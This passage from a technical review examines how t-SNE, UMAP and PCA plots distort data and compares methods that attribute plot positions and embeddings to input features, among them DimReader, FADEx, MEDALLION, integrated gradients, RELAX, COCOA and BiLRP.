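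Visual analytics may not be typical of science as a whole. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) found in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* that papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used linear methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. But those papers, too, often used the plots to confirm conclusions as well as to explore.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

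Chari and Pachter go further than most critics and call two-dimensional plots "counter-productive" even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the full data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. Two lists of 30 that share 14 cells have a distance of about 0.7, so the plot typically kept fewer than half of a cell's nearest neighbours.

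For their best-known argument, they trained a network called Picasso to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances between cells as well as possible. They then measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on spread. They argued that if a deliberately arbitrary shape is as faithful as the standard plots, the shapes in those plots are arbitrary too.

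Lause and colleagues repeated these measurements and got the same results, but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. On the measures of neighbours and cell types described above, the elephant did as badly as PCA, keeping less than 5% of neighbours and predicting cell types with less than 62% accuracy. This refutes the claim that t-SNE plots are as arbitrary as the elephant. It does not answer the rest of the criticism, and Lause and colleagues say that they address only the elephant argument.

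A possible weakness in this reply was that the original studies had found the cell types by clustering. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same neighbour graph to the clustering algorithm and the plotting method, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated them while PCA and the elephant did not.

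Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its label less well in the plot than in higher dimensions, but Lause and colleagues found the plots about as good as the full data, or better. Lause and colleagues used 10 neighbours instead of 50 and partly different datasets, which may explain the difference. They also found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the full data, and took this as a sign that the original distances are too noisy to be worth preserving. The clearer separation may well make the plots easier to read, but t-SNE can also produce high scores for weakly separated clusters, so the higher scores are not evidence that the types are far apart.

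Both sides accept that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use the two coordinates for further calculations. They disagree about whether a distorted picture is a good place to start. Chari and Pachter object that viewers cannot tell which patterns come from the data and which from the method, so they will keep adjusting the settings until they see what they expected. The interviews give this objection some support, but it is weaker when a viewer can quickly check a pattern without the plot.

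### Finding errors and unexpected patterns

A t-SNE plot can help you find errors in a dataset, and these are often easy to check. A dot of one colour deep inside a group of another may be a mislabelled input, which you can usually confirm or rule out by opening the file. Copies of the same image should have nearly identical embeddings, so they tend to form tiny clumps, and a program can then compare the files. If dots coloured by hospital, microscope or date separate by colour, there may be a batch effect, meaning a difference in how people collected the data. De Bodt and colleagues cite cases of all three, and add that an oddly elongated shape can reveal that someone has left the sample numbers in the data as if they were a measurement.

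The plots are less useful for confirming that a dataset is clean. Checking a false alarm takes a few minutes, but an error that doesn't show in the plot goes unnoticed.

t-SNE plots can also suggest new questions. Some of the reviewers found groups of retracted papers in a map of biomedical abstracts, and a common precursor of two kinds of cell in other data. De Bodt and colleagues compare such plots to microscopes and recommend using several, with different methods and settings, before testing any pattern on the full data by other means. They also ask researchers to report which analyses a plot prompted and what range of settings they tried, so readers can tell whether a pattern appeared at every perplexity or only at one.

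## Can input features be added to the plot afterwards?

t-SNE has no loadings, but the position of each dot still depends on the numbers passed to t-SNE. We can therefore ask how a dot would move if one of those numbers changed slightly. Several methods try to answer this and add the result to the plot as lines, arrows or scores. They are easiest to interpret when the plotting method receives raw measurements, such as petal lengths or gene activity. When it receives embeddings, the answers are about coordinates of the network, and someone still has to connect those to the input.

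### How would a dot move?

Grid lines on an ordinary scatterplot show what a change in position means. *DimReader* (Faust, Glickenstein and Scheidegger, 2017) draws curved versions of these lines on nonlinear plots. The user chooses a change, such as making each flower's petals slightly longer. The program computes which way each dot would move, fits a surface over the page that rises in those directions, and draws the surface's contour lines. The dots would move across these lines, and farthest where the lines are close together. On a PCA plot, the lines are straight, parallel and evenly spaced.

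DimReader computes the movements by replacing every number in the plotting program with a pair made up of the number and its rate of change. Adding the same amount to every input would leave all the distances unchanged, so no dot would move. DimReader therefore changes a random half of the inputs at a time and repeats this until it has changed them all.

For t-SNE, DimReader starts from the finished layout and runs one more step. This is fast, but it gives the first step a dot would take, not where it would settle. With 1,000 handwritten digits, DimReader took 314 seconds and t-SNE alone took 88.

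On a standard set of iris measurements, DimReader showed that t-SNE had spread out a group containing two species according to petal length and width. Colouring the dots by petal length would show how it varies across the plot, but not whether it affected where the dots were placed. Faust and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks up each point's finished position in a table. The plot and its colours would be the same, but changing a flower's petal length would not move its dot, because the program never uses petal length.

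Changing a single pixel is rarely interesting, so for images DimReader can search for the combination of pixel changes that moves the dots most. For a picture of a high-heeled shoe, that combination filled in the arch, which made the shoe look flat.

Corbugy, Marion and Frénay (2024), in *Gradient-based explanation for non-linear non-parametric dimensionality reduction*, work from t-SNE's formulas instead of its program. At a finished layout, the gradient of the loss $C$ is zero for every dot. If the vector $z_i$ changes slightly, its dot has to move until the gradient is zero again. With all other dots held still, this gives

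$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial z_i} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y_i^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y_i\,\partial z_i}.$$

The last factor describes how the change pushes on the dot, and the inverse converts that push into a movement. The result has one column per feature. Features can be ranked by the length of their columns, and each column can be drawn as an arrow on the plot.

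In *Visualizing stability*, Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026) extended the calculation so that all the dots can move together. The amount of computation grows with roughly the cube of the number of points, so the full analysis is demanding above about 10,000 points. For 48 averaged samples of immune cells, each dot depended almost entirely on its own sample, so holding the others still would have made little difference. But for eight samples of a bacterium taken over time, the whole layout was very sensitive to the third sample. The most influential genes in the bacterium were those that produce the antibiotic actinorhodin, and a separate analysis of the bacterium's proteins identified the same group.

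People can also misread the arrows. In *Insight-SNE*, Corbugy, Septon and colleagues (2024) tested an interactive version with four regular t-SNE users. All four found it helpful, but one thought the arrows repeated what the colours showed, when in fact the colours gave a feature's value and the arrows gave the effect of increasing it.

### What sets a chosen group apart?

A viewer may care less about single dots than about why a group stands apart. With the tool that Salmanian, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) describe in *DimVis*, the user draws a loop around a group in a UMAP plot. The software then trains a classifier to tell the points inside the loop from those outside, using the original features. The classifier is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small table for some pairs:

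$$\text{score}(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(z_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(z_j, z_k).$$

Each curve shows which values count towards membership of the group. In an example with breast cancer data, one group depended mainly on clump thickness, while another depended on a combination of cell size and chromatin.

Salmanian and colleagues also describe an imaginary doctor who explores records of 768 patients tested for diabetes. One group in the plot has two parts. The classifier identifies the left part with perfect precision and recall, and the doctor concludes that both parts have very low insulin but differ in skin thickness, which is moderate in one and close to zero in the other. However, this dataset records many missing insulin and skin measurements as zero, so the grouping probably reflects which measurements were taken rather than physical differences between patients. DimVis identified the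 right columns, but explaining the grouping required knowing how the data were collected.

The classifier also uses no information about how UMAP places points. It finds features that distinguish the group, and if two features always occur together, it can use either or both.

### Estimating the movement from neighbours

Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, need only the vectors passed to the plotting method and the finished plot, so their method works with t-SNE, UMAP and others. For a vector $z$ with dot $y$, FADEx takes the nearest neighbours $z_\ell$ in the data and their dots $y_\ell$. It then looks for a matrix $J$ that turns differences in the data into differences on the page:

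$$\hat J = \arg\min_J \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\big\lVert J(z_\ell - z) - (y_\ell - y)\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert J\rVert^2, \qquad w_\ell = e^{-\lVert z_\ell - z\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This is weighted least squares. The weights $w_\ell$ give close neighbours more influence, and the last term, with $\alpha = 0.1$ by default, discourages large entries in $J$. The result estimates how changing each feature would move the dot. If there are more than 50 features, FADEx first runs PCA on the neighbourhood, then converts the result back to the original features.

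A singular value decomposition of $\hat J$ then finds two perpendicular directions in the data, $v_1$ and $v_2$, along which a change moves the dot. The singular values $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2$ give the size of the movement along each. The score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = |v_{1j}\,z_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\,|v_{2j}\,z_j|.$$

The formula multiplies by the feature's own value, so a feature with a value of zero always scores zero, even if changing it would move the dot a long way. For example, if black is stored as zero, a black pixel can never count as important.

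In a test of the estimated movements, $J$ fitted on 70% of each point's neighbours predicted the directions of the other 30% well when the neighbourhood had a suitable size, often about a tenth of the dataset. The predictions were better at high perplexity, where the layout is smoother.

Another test used three clusters in 12 dimensions, each created by shifting a different set of four features. FADEx gave the highest average scores to the correct four features every time. This test was easier than it sounds, because shifted features have larger absolute values. Multiplying by those values would raise their scores even if $\hat J$ treated all twelve features alike.

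The researchers also removed the 15 highest-scoring of 64 pixels from pictures of the digit 0 and redrew the plot. With FADEx's choice of pixels, the group of zeros largely broke up and mixed with other digits. With the t-SNE gradients of Corbugy and colleagues, the group moved but mostly stayed together. If removing a pixel means setting it to zero, the test favours FADEx, which never selects pixels that are already zero. The t-SNE gradients can select such pixels, and removing them changes nothing.

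Meneses and colleagues compare FADEx with DimReader, the t-SNE gradients and three other methods. LXDR fits a local linear model for each plot axis. ClusterShapley scores how much each feature contributes to membership of given clusters. FeatureClock fits linear models to directions in the plot.

| Method | Scores per feature | Plotting methods | Speed | Measures distortion | Must be able to plot new points |
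|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DimReader | Gradient-based | Limited | Slow | No | No |
| FeatureClock | One | Any | Medium | No | No |
| ClusterShapley | One | Any | Medium | No | Yes |
| LXDR | Several | Limited | Fast | No | Yes |
| t-SNE gradients | Several | t-SNE only | Fast | No | No |
| FADEx | One | Any | Faster | Yes | No |

FADEx's developers assigned these ratings, and some are debatable. For example, their text describes ClusterShapley as giving one score per cluster. In their tests, explaining a single point among 5,000 handwritten digits took 0.46 seconds with FADEx, 1.46 with LXDR, 2.10 with the t-SNE gradients and 7.25 with ClusterShapley.

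### Training a network to reproduce the plot

*MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict each data point's position in an existing plot. This network, a surrogate for the plotting method, minimises the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. Because the surrogate is an ordinary network, researchers can explain it with integrated gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The surrogate can also place new points in the plot. In a variant called MEDAL, a second network is trained to reconstruct the original data from the plotted positions.

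The first test used a t-SNE plot of handwritten digit images with 64 pixels each. Nobody knows the correct pixel scores for such a plot, so Jung and colleagues compared their scores with those from two classifiers they had trained to recognize the digits. The table shows the average per-image correlations for their method and for two earlier methods that fit simple local models.

| Method | Correlation with neural classifier | Correlation with random forest |
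|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| MEDAL variant | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| BIR | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| LIMEADE | −0.02 | 0.04 |

MEDALLION clearly did better than the earlier methods, although its correlations were moderate. The comparison with the neural classifier favours it somewhat, because both sets of scores came from integrated gradients, but it also led in the comparison with the random forest. A larger problem is that t-SNE did not use the digit labels, so the pixels most useful for identifying a digit need not be the ones that determined its position.

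The researchers then applied the method to a t-SNE plot of immune cells from a cancer study, with 6,912 genes per cell. The ten highest-scoring genes for B cells included *CD79B* and *MS4A1*, which biologists already use to identify them. For natural killer cells, which had no distinct region in the plot, the top genes included the known markers *NKG7* and *GNLY*.

A second dataset contained the mouse brain cells that de Bodt and colleagues had also plotted. Known markers ranked highly for several types of neuron and for oligodendrocytes, a type of support cell, but not for astrocytes, another type of support cell. MEDAL had also reconstructed astrocytes poorly, and the researchers advise caution about them.

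These results make biological sense, but they are weak evidence about how t-SNE arranged the cells. Marker genes differ strongly between cell types, so many methods that compare regions of the plot would find them, even if those methods did not explain the arrangement.

Jung and colleagues had also planned to compare MEDALLION with the t-SNE gradients. They wrote their own version from the published description, but left it out because it took 14 hours and returned scores near zero everywhere. That runtime is hard to reconcile with FADEx's "fast" rating, which is based on explaining one point at a time. Explaining all 5,000 digits at 2.10 seconds each would take almost three hours. But those digits had many more pixels than the ones in the MEDALLION test, so the difference between timing one point and timing all of them may not explain the whole gap. Meneses and colleagues obtained usable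 rankings from the same method on 64-pixel digits, which suggests that the near-zero scores could come from the new implementation or its settings, though neither paper identifies the cause.

### When the plotted vectors come from a network

All these methods explain only the step from the vectors to the plot. If the vectors are embeddings, the "features" they score are the network's coordinates, so they have the same problem as PCA loadings on embeddings. For the animal photographs, even a perfect method would give the same explanation, the first coordinate, for encoders A, B and C.

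A similar problem arises in a simpler setting in *Natively Interpretable t-SNE*, by Couplet, Lambert and colleagues. Their version of t-SNE produces a list of feature weights for every dot. In the main example, a plot of mouse brain cells, the features are principal components rather than genes because the researchers ran PCA first. Anyone with the PCA loadings can convert these weights into weights on the genes that went into the PCA. With a neural network, the conversion needs the encoder's Jacobian at each input, as described earlier.

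Meneses and colleagues applied FADEx to embeddings from VGG16, an image network they had trained further on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE. Each of the 512 coordinates was the average of one channel, a seven-by-seven grid of activity that roughly follows the layout of the photograph. They could therefore take the ten highest-scoring channels for a photograph and show where in the picture those channels were active.

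In most photographs, the channels were active on the animals' faces. A few small groups at the top of the plot contained both cats and dogs, and in those photographs the channels were active on wire fences and grids. One cat appeared among the dogs, apparently because some channels were active on its legs.

This gives a viewer much more information than a list of coordinate numbers, and the fences are a plausible shortcut that a viewer could not have identified from the plot alone. But each cell in the grid draws on a large area of the photograph, so activity over a fence doesn't prove that the fence caused it. It also doesn't show that the network uses fences to tell cats from dogs. Meneses and colleagues suggest that the highlighted features match those behind the network's decisions, but say that this needs further investigation. The technique also depends on channels that keep the layout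 of the image, and a coordinate of a sentence embedding usually has no such map back to the words.

### The same plot from different features

A surrogate trained to predict positions on the plot directly from the raw inputs can place every dot correctly while using different input features from the encoder. Its explanations would be in terms of pixels or words, but those may not be the ones the encoder uses.

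Suppose encoder A produced the embeddings of the four original photographs, and PCA produced the plot. For each feature, the table shows how far a dot actually moves horizontally when the feature goes from 0 to 1, and how far two surrogates predict it will move. The second surrogate is a least-squares fit like FADEx's, applied to the raw inputs with a negligible penalty.

| Route from photograph to plot | Stripes | Watermark | Tilt |
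|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A, then PCA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A network that learned the watermark | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Least-squares fit to the neighbours | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

All three place the four dots perfectly. Integrated gradients would correctly show that the first surrogate relies on the watermark, but this would be exactly wrong about encoder A. The least-squares fit divides the effect equally between stripes and watermark because the two never differ in these photographs, and would give the same answer for encoders B and C. Only photographs that break this pattern, such as the fifth one, could reveal the first surrogate's mistake.

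Jung and colleagues concede that their own surrogate, too, can reproduce a plot accurately without using the features in the same way as the plotting method. If t-SNE runs on the raw photographs, with no encoder, stripes and watermark must have equal influence, since swapping the two columns leaves every distance unchanged. Yet a surrogate could reproduce the plot from the watermark alone. The researchers add that such errors are hard to check for, because there are generally no correct feature scores to compare with.

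Methods that differentiate t-SNE itself, such as those of Corbugy and colleagues and of Zabel and colleagues, avoid this problem because they don't replace t-SNE with another model. If the vectors are embeddings, the derivatives from these methods can be combined with the encoder's, so neither step needs a surrogate. The result still describes only small changes around one input in one finished layout.

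### Explaining a gap that does not exist

Errors in a plot also carry over into explanations of it. In the experiment by Haridas and Murray, t-SNE broke an evenly spaced line of points into pieces. If a user drew a loop around one piece, a classifier like the one in DimVis could separate it from the rest almost perfectly, because its points occupy one stretch of the line. The user would see a high accuracy and a clear range of values, and might conclude that the feature had a natural threshold there, even though the gap exists only in the plot.

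Derivatives can miss the same error. A derivative taken just before one of the sudden jumps that Liu and colleagues found shows only a small, smooth movement.

Some of the methods can help find distortions. DimReader's lines changed abruptly at a gap in a plot of two interlocked rings, which suggested that t-SNE had torn one of them. FADEx uses $\lambda_1$, the largest singular value, to estimate how much the plot stretches the data around each point. In tests on seven datasets, the correlation between this estimate and a direct comparison of distances in t-SNE plots ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, so the estimate is only a rough guide for some data. When the original vectors are available, it is safer to check them for points in the gap before asking which features explain it.

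## Which methods do show what input features a representation uses?

To find out which input features an encoder uses, one has to run it on altered inputs or compute the gradients of its outputs with respect to its inputs. PCA and t-SNE do neither. Attribution methods do, but researchers designed most of them for classifiers. The user picks one output, such as the probability of "dog", and the method divides it among the pixels. An encoder outputs hundreds of numbers with no known meaning, so the user has no obvious one to pick.

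### Reducing the embedding to one number

One solution is to attribute each coordinate separately and combine the results. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) compares several ways of combining them. Positive and negative scores can cancel in a plain average, so scores of −1, 1, 0 and 0 have the same average as four zeros. The paper therefore also uses the variance and the average of the absolute values.

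A plain average also depends on the choice of coordinates. Encoder A's two coordinates are $3s$ and $t$, so the average gradient is 1.5 for stripes and 0.5 for tilt. Rotating the embeddings by 45 degrees leaves every distance unchanged but changes the average gradient to 2.12 for stripes and 0 for tilt.

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this by attributing an inner product. They hold the input of interest, $x$, fixed and let a second input, $x'$, vary:

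$$g_x(x') = f(x)^{\top} f(x').$$

This is a single number for each $x'$, so any standard attribution method can explain its value at $x' = x$. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change inner products, so it doesn't change the scores either. The method is called label-free because it needs no labels.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced one such method, integrated gradients. The user chooses a baseline input $b$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then follows a straight line from $b$ to $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

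$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_x}{\partial x'_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The gradient at $x$ alone can miss a feature that matters. For example, the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although its value is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives the correct total of 1, because the slope along the path from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second.

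This is an instance of completeness, which means the scores add up to the difference between the function's values at the input and at the baseline. For the inner product, they add up to $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - f(x)^{\top}f(b)$, which equals the squared length of the embedding if the baseline's embedding is zero.

Photograph 3 has stripes and a watermark but no tilt, so its input is (1, 1, 0). The baseline is (0, 0, 0). Encoders A, B and C all give this photograph the embedding (3, 0), so $g_x(x')$ is three times the first coordinate of $f(x')$.

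| Encoder | $g_x(x')$ | Stripes | Watermark | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9s$ | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | $9w$ | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C | $4.5s + 4.5w$ | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 9, the squared length of (3, 0). The scores differ between three encoders whose plots were identical. Stripes and watermark have equal values at every point on the path, but the gradient measures how the encoder would respond if only one of them changed.

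All three encoders respond to tilt, but tilt scores zero here because this photograph is not tilted. For photograph 4, which is tilted, $g_x$ has an additional term $t$, and tilt scores 1. The scores explain the embedding of only one input, so we need to score many inputs to find out what an encoder uses in general.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the approach on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and CIFAR-10 photographs. Replacing the highest-scoring features with baseline values moved the embedding much farther than replacing random features did. Integrated gradients did better on this test than the other attribution methods for all three encoders.

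They also compared four encoders of digit images, which were trained to reconstruct the images, remove noise, fill in missing parts or classify the digits. For each pair of encoders, the average correlation between pixel scores was between 0.31 and 0.44. The encoders relied on partly different pixels even though they were trained on the same images.

### Which parts of an image hold its embedding in place?

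Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, hide random parts of an image and measure how similar the embedding remains to the original. With $N$ random masks $M_n$, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), the score of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\!\big(f(x),\, f(x \odot M_n)\big)\,M_{n,i},$$

where $x \odot M_n$ is the masked image. A pixel scores highly if the embedding tends to stay similar when that pixel is visible. This doesn't require gradients, so it works with any encoder.

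In a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, RELAX gave the front bird high scores for all three encoders tested. A supervised network and SwAV, a self-supervised one, also responded to the background bird, but SimCLR responded little to it.

The researchers used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their formula gives an error of about 0.03 for that many masks, and reducing it to 0.01 would require about 26,500.

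Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between embeddings, so it can miss changes that would show in a plot. If we remove the watermark from photograph 3, encoder C's embedding changes from (3, 0) to (1.5, 0). The dot moves halfway across the PCA plot, but the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is 1. Distances or inner products are therefore better measures for explaining positions in a PCA plot.

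### Why is an input in one group and not another?

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, propose a method called COCOA. The user chooses a set of examples, the corpus $K$, and a contrasting set, the foil $F$. The method explains how much closer an input is to the first set than to the second:

$$\gamma(x') = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{c \in K}\cos\!\big(f(x'), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F}\cos\!\big(f(x'), f(v)\big).$$

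Any attribution method can then divide $\gamma$ among the pixels. If $K$ and $F$ are two clusters of embeddings, the scores show which pixels place an input nearer to one cluster than to the other.

Suppose $K$ contains photographs 3 and 4, $F$ contains photographs 1 and 2, and we use inner products instead of cosines. The difference between the two sets' mean embeddings is (3, 0). For photograph 4 under encoder A, stripes score 9 and tilt scores 0, because tilt doesn't help separate the two sides of the rectangle. The label-free method gave tilt a score of 1 because tilt affects the embedding.

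In one test, Lin and colleagues used a network that classifies X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal. They started with a blurred X-ray and restored the pixels in order of their scores, while tracking the network's probability for the corpus class. A higher average probability means that the scores identified the right pixels sooner. These are the results with integrated gradients:

| Scores | Corpus is the X-ray's own class | Corpus is the other class |
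|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 0.631 | 0.394 |
| COCOA | 0.807 | 0.647 |
| Random order | 0.624 | 0.406 |

Label-free scores were no better than a random order here, though on ImageNet photographs they were clearly better than random when the corpus was the image's own class. They explain only an X-ray's similarity to itself, so they cannot be expected to identify what makes it resemble the other class. COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus if the encoder has learned nothing about that corpus, a limitation stated in its paper.

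### Which features make two inputs similar?

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, the method that revealed the shared annotations on the chest X-rays. BiLRP divides the similarity of two inputs among pairs of features, one from each input. The paper contrasts this with t-SNE, which helps people survey a whole dataset but does not explain why two particular inputs are similar.

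For a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$, the division is exact:

$$f(x)^{\top}f(x') = \sum_{i,j} \big(W_i^{\top}W_j\big)\,x_i\,x'_j,$$

where $W_i$ is the column of $W$ for feature $i$. Photographs 3 and 4 have an inner product of 9 under encoders A, B and C. Under A, all of it comes from stripes in one photograph paired with stripes in the other. Under B, it comes from the two watermarks. Under C, it divides equally among four pairs, including stripes in one photograph with the watermark in the other, and each pair contributes 2.25.

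For deep networks, BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from an output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it. BiLRP does this for each coordinate of both images' embeddings, then combines the results.

When the researchers applied BiLRP to the image network VGG-16, they found that the similarity of two photographs came from a match between the large animal in one and a small white calf at the edge of the other. A viewer would expect the match to be between the large animals in the two photographs. In frames from a football video, part of the similarity came from a corner flag that stayed still while the player moved.

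### Newer embedding models

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) survey ways to explain why a model scores two texts as similar. They argue that scoring single words is not enough, because similarity depends on how the two texts interact. The label-free method, which holds one input fixed, can still be used, but it cannot show which word matched which. Under encoder C, for example, it gives stripes a score of 4.5 without showing that half of this comes from pairing stripes with the watermark.

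The integrated Jacobians method extends integrated gradients to two inputs and scores every pair of words. In the exact version, the scores add up to the predicted similarity, but the model needs additional training first. An approximate version works on unmodified models. Both versions require a lot of computation because they run two backward passes through the network for each embedding coordinate, or 1,536 passes for embeddings of 768 numbers.

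Some models compare sets of word vectors directly, which makes it easy to see which vectors match. But Opitz and colleagues warn that each word's final vector also contains information from the surrounding words, so two vectors can match even when the words at those positions don't.

Researchers now apply pairwise methods to models that embed images and text together. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians on CLIP to score each pair of a word and an image patch. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) computes pair scores using game theory and notes that most earlier explanations of CLIP were heat maps that scored each word and patch separately. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adds pair scores to existing heat-map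 methods. On CLIP, SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2, the pair scores recovered matches between words and objects that the original heat maps missed.

*HiLRP* (2026) compares the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image, and attributes their similarity to pixels. This identifies what the encoder relies on to treat the two as the same picture. *From What to How* (2025) attributes CLIP's output to learned internal components instead of pixels, and looks for images in which the model relies on an unexpected component.

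### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to alter one feature, hold everything else the same, and measure how far the full embedding moves:

$$\Delta = \lVert f(x_{\text{altered}}) - f(x)\rVert.$$

If the embedding moves, the encoder responds to that change.

The test can also distinguish encoders that integrated gradients cannot. Encoder D, described earlier, has the first coordinate $3sw$, which is 3 only when stripes and watermark occur together. Encoder E has the first coordinate $3(s + w - sw)$, which is 3 if either is present. Both give the original four photographs the same embeddings as A, B and C. The table shows their integrated gradients scores for photograph 3 and how far its embedding moves when we remove one or both features.

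| Encoder | Score for stripes | Score for watermark | Shift without stripes | Shift without watermark | Shift without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stripes) | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B (watermark) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C (average of the two) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| D (both needed) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E (either is enough) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Encoders C, D and E have the same attribution scores but respond differently to the removals. Removing only the stripes or only the watermark has no effect on E, so a researcher who never removed both would conclude that neither matters. When features may substitute for each other, the researcher needs to alter them together as well as separately.

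Researchers can make such changes exactly in text. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) inserts a single token (a word or part of a word) into one sentence of a pair and measures how the similarity of their embeddings changes. Repeating this over many pairs identifies tokens that tend to increase similarity whatever the sentences are about.

Opitz and colleagues describe two other tests of this kind. Weller and colleagues had search models rank documents that differed only in a negation, and most did no better than random. Nikolaev and Padó built sentences with fixed structures and found that the similarity between two sentences depended more on shared nouns than on a shared predicate.

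Changing a photograph is harder, because an edit that removes a zebra's stripes may also blur the fur or leave visible edges. A researcher can check whether these side effects moved the embedding by making a similar edit that keeps the feature, such as replacing the stripes with different stripes. Almost any edit moves an embedding slightly, so it also helps to compare the shift with the usual distance between the embeddings of two photographs.

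Attribution can suggest which feature to change. For example, after BiLRP highlighted the logo, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted it into every truck photograph. In the football example, painting out the corner flag and measuring the similarity again would test BiLRP's explanation directly.

### Plotting altered pairs

A plot can show the result of such an experiment. The researcher computes PCA on the original embeddings, projects the embeddings of the altered inputs onto the same axes, and draws an arrow from each original to its altered version. With encoder A, removing the stripes from photograph 3 moves its dot three units, onto the dot for photograph 1. The same change doesn't move the dot with encoder B. The researcher can interpret each arrow because they know exactly what changed in the input.

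A PCA projection never increases distances, so if the dot moves, the embedding must have moved at least as far. But the embedding may also have moved in a direction that the plot doesn't show, which would leave the dot still, so the plot should accompany $\Delta$ rather than replace it. t-SNE is less suitable because it has no fixed axes for placing new inputs, and its dots can jump across gaps after a tiny change.

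The arrows show only that the embedding depends on the feature. To find out whether the network's answer also depends on it, the researcher can compare the answers before and after the same change.

### How the baseline and the method affect the scores

A different baseline can change an attribution completely. If the baseline for photograph 3 is (0, 1, 0), a photograph with a watermark and no stripes, every score under encoder B is zero. The baseline already contains the watermark, so there is no difference to explain. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero for the same reason, even if the encoder relies on a dark object.

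For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a vector of zeros in place of each word as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that language models trained to predict the next word have never learned to treat zeros as missing information. Its model learned to fill in words hidden behind a mask token, so the paper uses that token as the baseline.

Even with the same baseline, two established methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley method switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers seems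 somewhat subjective.

They chose integrated gradients because it satisfies reasonable requirements, such as completeness and equal scores for features that play equal roles. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these requirements single out integrated gradients only after one has chosen a kind of attribution and a path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths also satisfy the main requirements, except possibly the one about equal roles.

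BiLRP relies on LRP, which fails another of the requirements. LRP can produce different scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, because its scores depend on each network's internal structure.

### Inputs that the encoder has never seen

Masked images are unlike ordinary photographs, so an embedding may move because the image looks strange rather than because the mask hides something important. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that masks change the distribution of pixel values, but report that this did not affect their explanations. Tests that judge an attribution by deleting high-scoring pixels have the same problem.

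If two features, such as stripes and a watermark, always occurred together in training, the training data did not determine how the encoder should respond to one without the other. Attribution and controlled changes both show how it does respond. That response is a real property of the encoder, but it may be an accident of training and may not affect any photograph the encoder processes in practice.

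### How reliable are the attributions?

There is usually no correct answer to compare attributions with. When a heat map looks wrong, the method may have failed, or the network may be using the wrong pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish these possibilities from the effects of unnatural inputs.

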